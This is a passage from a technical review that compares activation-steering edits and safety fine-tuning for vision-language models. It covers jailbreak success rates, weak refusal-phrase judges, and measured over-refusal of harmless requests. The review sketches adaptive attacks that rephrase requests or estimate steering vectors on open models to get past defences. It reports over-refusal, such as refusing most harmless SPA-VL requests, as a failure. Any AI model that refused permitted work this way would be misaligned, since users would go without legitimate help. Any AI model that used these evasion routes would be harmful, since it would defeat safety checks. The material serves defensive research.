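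Some vague replies may be a different type of refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes refusing because a request is harmful from refusing because a picture doesn't contain the answer. It uses harmless questions that the picture can't answer to build a steering direction that separates those a model declined from those it answered anyway. Researchers could check whether CMRM pushes hidden states in a similar direction. If it does, the edit has made the model uncertain, which is not the same as making it recognise harm.

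### Safer than the model was on text

On the jailbreak prompts with original images, CMRM's sample-level edit lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate to 4.55%, below the 12.73% for the same prompts as text alone. CMRM is supposed to undo the effect of adding an image, so one might expect it to bring the unsafe rate no lower than the text-only rate.

This isn't necessarily a sign of suppression. The ideal state in CMRM's derivation keeps the picture's content, so the prompt plus a caption is arguably a fairer baseline than the prompt alone. With captions, the unsafe rate was 4.85%, almost the same as after the edit. A description of an everyday photograph may distract the model from a jailbreak prompt, and the photograph may do the same once the edit removes its side effects.

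That explanation doesn't fit the results for ShareGPT4V. Its unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts was 10.23% for text alone and 8.33% with captions, but fell to 1.14% (3 of 264 responses) after the sample-level edit. The dataset-level edit also lowered the rate below both baselines, and both edits did the same on VLSafe. CMRM must therefore be doing more than restoring the backbone's behaviour, either by shifting hidden states past the text-only state or by producing confused replies that the judge rates as safe.

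Harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones would help to tell these apart. Suppose two edits gave the following invented refusal rates, in per cent:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40 | 5 |
| Edit A | 95 | 8 |
| Edit B | 95 | 60 |

The two edits look identical on harmful requests, but edit A has made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while edit B has mostly made it refuse. The MOSSBench benchmark allows this comparison because it contains harmless image requests that look dangerous, as well as harmful counterparts.

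Having people sort the safe replies by type would also help, particularly for requests that the text-only model answered harmfully and the edited model did not. A third check is to add a random vector of the same length. If that also lowers the unsafe rate, the edit may be working by damaging the model. Yin and colleagues ran this control on a related edit at a single layer, and the random direction did not increase refusals. That counts against damage as the general explanation, but CMRM needs its own control because it edits all 32 layers.

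### What the judges count as safe

Liu and colleagues define the unsafe rate in two ways. Their appendix describes it as the share of instructions that receive harmful responses, but their main text says that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, determines whether a response is safe, "equivalently, a refusal". The general advice on skiing safely is harmless but not a refusal, so it is safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second. Counting only refusals as safe would make CMRM seem less safe than it is, while counting every harmless response as safe would give it full credit for confused replies. Liu and colleagues do not report checking the judge against human ratings.

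Zou and colleagues test ShiftDC with a list of 50 words and phrases, and count a response as safe if it contains any of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "However", "I don't know", "In fact", "responsible" and "avoid". If a user asked how to bake bread and the model replied, "Knead the dough for ten minutes. However, avoid adding too much flour," the rule would count the reply as a refusal because it contains "However" and "avoid". A harmful answer containing either word would also count as safe. A refusal such as "I won't help with that" would count as a successful attack because it contains nothing on the list.

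Small differences in wording can change the result. The unedited answer about skis ends by saying "It is essential to ski responsibly", which doesn't match anything on the list. If the model had written "It's essential to", the rule would have classed the whole answer as safe.

The problem seems large enough to affect published scores. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Guo and colleagues who studied drift) reports an ASR of 86.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench's generated pictures, while Zou and colleagues measured 45.4%. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, but a longer list of phrases is a likely reason for the gap. Comparisons between methods scored with the same list are more reliable than the scores themselves, unless a method changes how often the model uses words like "However".

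Guo, Jiao and colleagues also compared phrase matching with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge calls 90% of responses safe and their decisions are unrelated, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Agreement of 82% therefore gives a kappa of 0, and agreement of 91% gives 0.5. Most kappa values in the experiment were negative or close to 0. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every response falls into one class, but a good score from one judge is still little help in predicting what the other would find.

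In another test, the same team told three VLMs to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". Phrase matching counted the apology as a refusal, so the measured ASR on FigStep fell almost to zero, and the measured refusal rate on the harmless questions of MM-Vet rose from 0 to nearly 100%. Yet the strongest model, InternVL2, was still answering the MM-Vet questions, with only slightly lower accuracy.

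The measured unsafe rate can also be too high. When Guo, Jiao and colleagues added image captions to one set of harmful requests, the measured ASR of the language model Qwen2.5-14B rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. They read the model's responses and found that it often declined without using any of the standard refusal phrases.

Using several judges reduces these errors. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, where three judges voted on each response, ShiftDC still lowered the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so at least part of its effect is real and not a product of its word list. But a vote can't separate refusals from evasive replies if all the judges check only for harm.

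### What the backbone never refused

ShiftDC's average scores combine two very different groups of requests. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, in per cent. The image columns give results for generated pictures with written words. The first row is a simple average of the eight categories with clearly harmful content, such as fraud and malware.

| Category | Text alone | Image, no edit | Image, ShiftDC |
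|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clearly harmful categories | 22.5 | 53.3 | 10.3 |
| Legal opinion | 82.3 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Financial advice | 97.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Health consultation | 90.0 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Government decision | 95.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Political lobbying | 95.5 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| All 13 categories | 49.2 | 70.5 | 43.6 |

The overall figure of 43.6% describes neither group well. ShiftDC removes most of the successful attacks in the clearly harmful categories. It hardly changes the ASRs for legal, financial and health advice, which lie between 92.5% and 99.0% across all three image formats.

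Zou and colleagues expected this, so they left these categories out of the safety direction. ShiftDC is meant to reactivate the backbone's existing safety training, but the backbone seldom declines such questions even as text. Removing an image's shift can't restore a refusal that the model wouldn't have given to the text alone.

It's also debatable whether these responses are unsafe. Under the benchmark's criteria for legal, financial and health questions, the model should admit that it isn't qualified to give professional advice. Many users would want an answer with a suitable warning, so an ASR of 98% here doesn't mean the same as 98% for malware. A developer who wants the warnings has to add a new behaviour, as Parekh and colleagues did with vectors that made a model recommend a professional more often.

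The high rates are also odd because ordinary answers about health or money often contain words like "However" and "avoid", which the rule would treat as signs of refusal. Yet almost none of these responses were counted as refusals. Zou and colleagues may have scored these categories differently than they describe.

In the clearly harmful categories, ShiftDC also lowers the ASR below the text-only level, to 10.3% compared with 22.5%. The largest gap is for malware, where the ASR is 59.6% on text and 10.2% after the edit. Zou and colleagues present these lower rates as surpassing the backbone. Part of the improvement comes from the captions, since replacing the image with a caption gives an average ASR of 18.8% over these eight categories. ShiftDC matches the captioned request along the safety direction, so the remaining drop must come from another part of the hidden state or from scoring errors.

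### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal needs a separate test. When Zou and colleagues asked edited VLMs whether harmless requests were harmful, false alarms barely rose. But the requests came from MME, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Instruct, which contain ordinary questions that few models would label harmful.

LLaVA-Instruct also supplied the safe examples for ShiftDC's safety direction. The nearly unchanged MM-Vet scores are better evidence, because they come from actual answers. They suggest that widespread refusal of everyday questions is unlikely, but they don't show whether the model would refuse a harmless question about a photograph of a kitchen knife.

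Zou and colleagues think ShiftDC avoids the excessive caution of safety prompts because it doesn't push every request the same way. They found that AdaShield's prompt moved hidden states towards "unsafe" in most layers, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. ShiftDC moves each state only to the position of the captioned request.

The argument follows from the formula, but it also means that ShiftDC can separate safe requests from unsafe ones only as well as the model does when it works from a caption instead of the picture. If the caption makes a harmless picture sound dangerous, the edit will reproduce that mistake. Zou and colleagues could have tested this by counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that come with alarming pictures.

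Guo, Jiao and colleagues ran something close to this test on AdaShield and on models fine-tuned with VLGuard. They asked for captions of safe images and, separately, for answers to MM-SafetyBench questions with the harmful content removed. Models with either defence often refused. Some of the reworded questions made no sense without their original images, so refusing those was reasonable, but that doesn't explain refusals to caption safe images. Similarly, in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a safety prompt made the newer Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, yet didn't reliably stop it from locating things in pictures for harmful purposes.

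Edits to hidden states can cause the same trouble. D'Incà and colleagues strengthened whatever each state already contained along their textual refusal direction d, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d

An unsafe rate measured at one strength would show neither how often the models refuse safe images nor what happens as the strength, α, changes. At α = 1, editing at most layers produced more refusals for unsafe images than for safe ones, but editing at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of requests to caption safe images. Raising α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more images, both unsafe and safe. Gemma 3 refused fewer safe images at its best layer, but its safety started to decline at α = 2.

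Their own method, MARS, tries to limit the damage with a gate. It subtracts the average state for randomly coloured images, c, and edits the original state only if what remains has a positive component along d:

h′ = h + rd, if (h − c) · d > 0

Here r is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of two averages, one for texts the model accepted and one for texts it refused. The published formula is simplified here because the size of the component cancels out. A harmless image that scores just above zero therefore gets the full push of length r, so the gate's accuracy matters a great deal. D'Incà and colleagues report that MARS improved safety on five models while preserving their usefulness.

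*Steering Away from Harm* (2024) uses a similar gate for VLMs and argues that a fixed edit strength is unworkable as a defence because it harms ordinary performance so much. The original CMRM results suggest that this claim is too broad, but Wei and colleagues found large performance losses with CMRM, which support it. Neither the CMRM paper nor Wei and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, so how often CMRM causes them remains unknown.

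Measuring over-refusal and general ability alongside safety need not be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues use a safety model to judge whether responses are harmful, count refusals on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, and measure accuracy on MMLU. They identify refusals of the harmless prompts by phrase matching, so some of the responses they count may not be refusals.

### Edits made for other reasons

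A developer may also steer a model for purposes unrelated to safety, such as getting it to follow a format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how such steering affects refusals in three text-only models from 2023 and 2024. One kind of edit made the models more willing to answer harmless questions, and the other made them write in JSON, a standard data format. Both vectors came only from harmless examples.

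Both edits worked as intended, but they also weakened safety. Steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be more willing to answer raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising, since the edit works by discouraging refusals. Steering Llama-2-7B-Chat toward JSON output raised the rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because a data format has no obvious connection with harm. Both edits also made existing automated jailbreak attacks more successful.

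The researchers found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few words of a response, where a model usually begins either a refusal or an answer. They also report that steering moved many harmful requests into the region of harmless ones. Their percentages for this come from a two-dimensional plot that distorts distances, so the evidence from the first few words is stronger.

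Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered model itself before release, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, layers or strength change. The same advice applies to a VLM that combines a safety edit with another edit, because a low unsafe rate measured with CMRM alone would not show how the model behaves after someone adds a vector for formatting or tone.

### Attackers who adapt

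Most of the tests described so far use fixed sets of requests written without the edit in mind, but a real attacker can try again after a refusal. *SteerProbe* (2026) tests three steering defences against an automated attacker that does this, on three VLMs and two benchmarks. The attacker learns which ways of rephrasing a request, in words, in the image or in both, tend to get past the defence while keeping the same intent. It sees only the model's responses and can make 500 queries for each defended model and benchmark before it moves on to new requests.

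The average share of harmful responses rose from 7.43% to 18.36%, with increases in every combination of model, benchmark and defence. The defences still stopped most requests, but scores on the original wording clearly overstated how well they worked. If an edit had fully restored a model's ability to recognise harm, its effect should depend less on phrasing, although ordinary safety training has the same weakness to some degree.

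This attacker didn't need to know that the model used steering, let alone which vectors. No published test of CMRM or ShiftDC appears to involve an attacker who knows this. Such a test would be realistic because the models are open and the methods are public, so someone attacking a hosted service could estimate similar vectors on their own copy of the model. Dataset-level CMRM is predictable because it applies the same correction to every request. ShiftDC adapts to each image but depends on the caption, so an attacker would have reason to look for pictures that the model describes as harmless.

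## When is fine-tuning the better choice?

A developer who controls a VLM's weights and has suitable safety data can usually prevent more harmful responses by fine-tuning the model than by editing its hidden states. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to refuse requests that its backbone would have answered. The main drawback is that the fine-tuned model may also refuse harmless requests, sometimes most of them. Edits make more sense when the developer can't train the model or needs a change that's easy to switch off.

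### How VLGuard teaches a model to refuse

The best evidence comes from VLGuard, a safety dataset that Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. The training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, drawn from collections of private photographs, hateful memes, dangerous objects and deceptive adverts. For each harmful image, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote one instruction and a refusal explaining the problem. For each harmless image, it wrote two instructions, one with an answer and the other with a refusal, which brought the total to about 3,000 examples.

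Zong and colleagues used the safety examples in two ways. Mixed training adds them to the data used to train the model on images, and they make up 0.3% of the examples in LLaVA-1.5's second training stage. Post-hoc training fine-tunes the finished VLM on the safety examples and 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc training took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors (GPUs).

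Both kinds of training lowered that model's ASR on FigStep, where the harmful instructions are written in images, from 90.4% to zero. On the harmful images in VLGuard's own test set, the ASR fell from 72.6% to below 1%. These scores come from matching refusal phrases, but Llama Guard also flagged no FigStep responses as unsafe after training.

### VLGuard and CMRM on the same requests

Liu and colleagues tested VLGuard's two versions of LLaVA-1.5 alongside CMRM. The table gives unsafe rates (%) with the original images, followed by two usefulness scores.

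| Model and method | VLSafe | Jailbreak prompts | LLaVA-Bench-COCO | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 61.53 | 21.52 | 79.20 | 68.03 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 2.03 | 0.76 | 87.80 | 69.28 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23 | 2.27 | 88.10 | 67.32 |
| CMRM, dataset-level | 5.41 | 8.33 | 78.70 | 65.89 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 3.15 | 4.55 | 77.30 | 66.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, unchanged | 31.80 | 12.42 | 89.70 | 73.10 |
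| VLGuard, mixed | 1.13 | 0.38 | 90.40 | 72.84 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.56 | 0.00 | 87.50 | 72.15 |
| CMRM, dataset-level | 4.95 | 4.92 | 90.50 | 73.20 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 0.79 | 3.03 | 89.60 | 72.65 |

Liu and colleagues write that CMRM has a lower unsafe rate than VLGuard "in several scenarios". Counting the tests with blank and noisy images, sample-level CMRM beats one of the VLGuard models in 2 of 24 comparisons, and dataset-level CMRM never does. Both wins are for LLaVA-1.5-13B on VLSafe, and the differences are so small that they could easily be chance. With the original images, sample-level CMRM left 7 unsafe responses and VLGuard's mixed training left 10. With noisy images, sample-level CMRM left 8 and VLGuard's post-hoc training left 9.

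The CMRM paper also calls its comparison with VLGuard unfair, because VLGuard involves training and a curated safety dataset. But dataset-level CMRM has its own advantage, because its anchor requests resemble the test requests more closely than VLGuard's training examples do.

The 7B model's gain of almost nine points on LLaVA-Bench-COCO probably isn't a broad improvement. The 13B model had no similar gain, and ScienceQA scores barely changed. Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare responses to harmless requests, and these raters preferred the fine-tuned 7B models to the original about half the time. GPT-4 grades LLaVA-Bench-COCO and GPT-4V wrote VLGuard's responses, so GPT-4 may give higher scores to the style the model learned.

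### Refusing too much

On XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% before fine-tuning, 82.4% after mixed training and 80.8% after post-hoc training. Both fine-tuned versions still refused less often than Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on, which answered 74.0%. Post-hoc training has to include ordinary examples, because without them the model answered only 41.6%.

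Harmless questions about images exposed a bigger problem. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested VLGuard's models on requests from SPA-VL, another safety benchmark. It also tried machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose unwanted knowledge or behaviour without showing it example refusals. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all the training data came from VLGuard.

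| Training | Harmful VLGuard requests, ASR | Harmful SPA-VL requests, ASR | Harmless VLGuard requests refused | Harmless SPA-VL requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 46.42 | 0.36 | 14.72 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23 | 14.34 | 4.48 | 68.68 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23 | 13.58 | 2.69 | 60.38 |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.49 | 18.49 | 2.51 | 16.60 |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.29 | 17.73 | 1.25 | 18.11 |

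Tests on VLGuard's own harmless requests gave almost no sign that the models would refuse most of SPA-VL's. Some of the SPA-VL requests may be borderline, since even the original model refuses 15% of them, but that can't explain a rise to more than 60%. Chen and colleagues found that the models had partly learned to refuse based on a request's wording rather than its meaning, which can cause false refusals and let harmful requests through.

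The two unlearning methods work differently. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model away from its original predictions on unsafe examples. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is closer to activation editing, because it trains the weights to move the hidden states of unsafe examples towards a random vector r. It minimises the average of

‖h(x) − cr‖²

where h(x) is the hidden state of example x at a chosen layer and c sets the length of the target. Further training terms preserve the model's behaviour on harmless examples.

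RMU and NPO both avoided most of the extra refusals, but RMU did so partly because its model rarely refuses anything. On harmful VLGuard requests, 93.96% of the RMU model's responses were irrelevant and 4.75% were refusals. NPO produced about as many irrelevant responses as refusals. Users can't tell what went wrong from an irrelevant response, just as they can't from the confused replies that some CMRM edits produce.

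A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether harmless SPA-VL requests received irrelevant answers. RMU lowered accuracy on four ordinary question-answering benchmarks by less than two points, so most everyday answers must still be relevant. It is less clear whether answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones are relevant too. CMRM's rate of over-refusal is unknown, so the two approaches can't be compared on this point.

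### Harms the backbone doesn't refuse

Fine-tuning can add refusals that the backbone never gave, which removing an image's shift cannot do. VLGuard's training set includes 100 harmful examples about professional advice, an area where ShiftDC made almost no difference. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 models refused every request in FigStep, which also covers financial advice.

Fine-tuning may protect against some harms that are missing from the training examples. Zong and colleagues trained a model on 500 safety images after removing everything related to privacy, and it still refused every privacy-related harmful image in their test. However, GPT-4V wrote the instructions for the training and test images in the same way. Given the later findings about surface wording, the model may have been responding to the style of the requests. A stronger test would take the untrained category from a different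 benchmark.

An edit can also add a behaviour, but the developer then needs examples of that behaviour, which reduces the edit's advantage over fine-tuning.

### Matching the method to the change

Ostermann and colleagues compare adaptation methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (how well changes combine), usability and reversibility. They recommend updating weights when a change should be global, persistent and general, and steering when it should be contextual, conditional or temporary.

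Fine-tuning suits a developer who wants a safer model, because refusal of harmful requests is usually meant to be permanent and to apply everywhere. If the developer just wants to correct a side effect that appears only when a user attaches an image, editing is a better fit because the change is conditional.

Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". VLGuard largely avoids the usual objection to fine-tuning, that it needs a lot of data and computing power. The practical differences between VLGuard and CMRM are as follows.

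| | VLGuard fine-tuning | Dataset-level CMRM | Sample-level CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 3,000 safety examples with responses, plus ordinary examples | At least 288 requests, without responses | No anchor dataset |
| Access | Weights, and enough memory to train them | Hidden states while the model runs | Hidden states while the model runs |
| Work added to each request | None | One vector addition per layer | Two extra passes |
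| Undoing the change | Reload the old weights | Switch off the edit | Switch off the edit |
| After a model update | Train and test again | Estimate the vectors and test again | Test again, including the strength |
| Harms the backbone answers | Can learn to refuse them from examples | Not designed to add refusals | Not designed to add refusals |

Fine-tuning can also be reversible, which makes reversibility a smaller advantage for edits. VLGuard works with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. A developer can store these matrices separately and remove them later. Post-hoc training with LoRA still brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on FigStep to zero.

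Access to hidden states can be harder to arrange than access to weights. CREST, Gan and colleagues' method for specialised text models, has to change hidden states, so they ran it with Hugging Face's standard generation software. They ran the comparison methods with vLLM, which is designed to serve many requests quickly. They say that moving either kind of method to the other software would amount to reimplementing it. A fine-tuned model can run on the same software as the original if its architecture is unchanged.

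Fine-tuning also has an advantage when a developer publishes the model, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the safety training with them. Hidden-state edits work only if the user also installs the code that applies them. Later training can still damage the safety training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) documents this for VLMs, with examples of fine-tuned models giving misaligned responses to general questions about images.

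Maintenance matters most for a developer with many specialised copies of one model. Repeating safety training for every copy requires substantial compute in total, even if a single run needs little. HyperSafe reduces this work by generating a safety network for each new copy, but preparing HyperSafe itself takes a lot of compute.

### When does training save computing time?

Fine-tuning costs computing time once, while an edit can cost a little on every response. If training takes G GPU-hours and the edit adds t seconds of GPU time per response, the two costs match after N responses:

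N = 3,600G / t

Suppose training takes 4 GPU-hours and the edit adds 0.29 seconds per response, the increase that Liu and colleagues measured for sample-level CMRM on VLSafe. The total added time then equals the training time after about 50,000 responses (14,400 seconds / 0.29 seconds). A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would reach that number in five days.

The break-even point depends heavily on the training time and the delay the edit adds to each response. VLGuard's post-hoc training took less than 2 GPU-hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which lowers the break-even point to about 25,000 responses or fewer. But on the jailbreak prompts, the same edit added only 0.05 seconds per response, so the added time would equal 4 hours of training only after 288,000 responses.

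The 0.29 seconds is also a poor measure of GPU time, because it partly reflects response length and a busy GPU can process several requests at once. The calculation hardly applies to a dataset-level edit, which needs almost no extra computation.

The formula leaves out the costs that probably matter most. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 4 hours of training cost $8, far less than the staff time needed to collect examples and check the results. Zong and colleagues limited their training set to 2,000 images because GPT-4V was expensive. A developer may need several training runs to find good settings, and an edit needs similar experiments to choose its layers and strength. Fine-tuning and editing both need testing for safety and over-refusal. Each model update may require new training, so the comparison should use the number of responses the service gives between updates.

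### Training the vector instead of the weights

An edit can also be trained. In *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) combined differences of means from three datasets into one vector v and added it to the hidden state at a single layer. They then adjusted v by reinforcement learning while keeping the VLM's weights fixed.

Each training example has a desired response and an undesired one. The method calculates how much the vector changes the probability of each:

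ratio = P(desired, with v) / P(desired, without v) − P(undesired, with v) / P(undesired, without v)

If v doubles the probability of the desired response and halves the probability of the undesired one, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Training uses this number together with a reward for non-toxic text and another intended to keep responses consistent with the image.

On Qwen2-VL-7B, the untrained vector, a simple difference of means, lowered the ASR on AdvBench from 75.00% to 10.96%. Training lowered it further to 6.38%, so most of the safety gain came from the untrained vector. Training made a bigger difference to the toxicity score, which was 30.65% without an edit, 20.97% with the untrained vector and 11.54% with the trained one. But the researchers used the same toxicity classifier for the reward and the test, so part of that gain may be specific to that classifier. They also derived the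 initial vector from the same three datasets they used to test safety.

The trained vector didn't lower Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-Vet score, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 28.60 to 20.19. The published formula for the image reward may contain a sign error, because it gives a higher reward when the hidden states of an image and its caption are less similar, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

### Using an edit on a fine-tuned model

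Neither Wu et al. nor Liu et al. tested an edit on a model that had already had safety fine-tuning. Ostermann et al. describe how steering interacts with trained safety behaviour as an open question, and warn that the two could conflict.

Fine-tuning could conflict with CMRM. If VLGuard training made a model more cautious whenever it received an image, a blank image would move the hidden state partly towards refusal, and subtracting that shift would make the model less safe. A developer should therefore measure the shift again after fine-tuning and check its direction before subtracting it.

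Text-only safety training might combine better with an edit. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety examples without images, its ASR fell from 6.45% to zero on AdvBench's text requests but only from 90.4% to 87.0% on FigStep, so the new refusals hardly transferred to images. ShiftDC could help because it compares each image request with a captioned version that the model may now refuse. A developer could then cover a new kind of harm with text examples alone, which are easier to collect than images.

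A developer could also use an edit as a temporary fix while preparing training data. To decide whether to keep the edit after fine-tuning, the developer would need to compare the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the edit. The harmless requests in this test should come from a source that supplied no training examples. Otherwise, the developer could miss over-refusal as severe as VLGuard's on SPA-VL.
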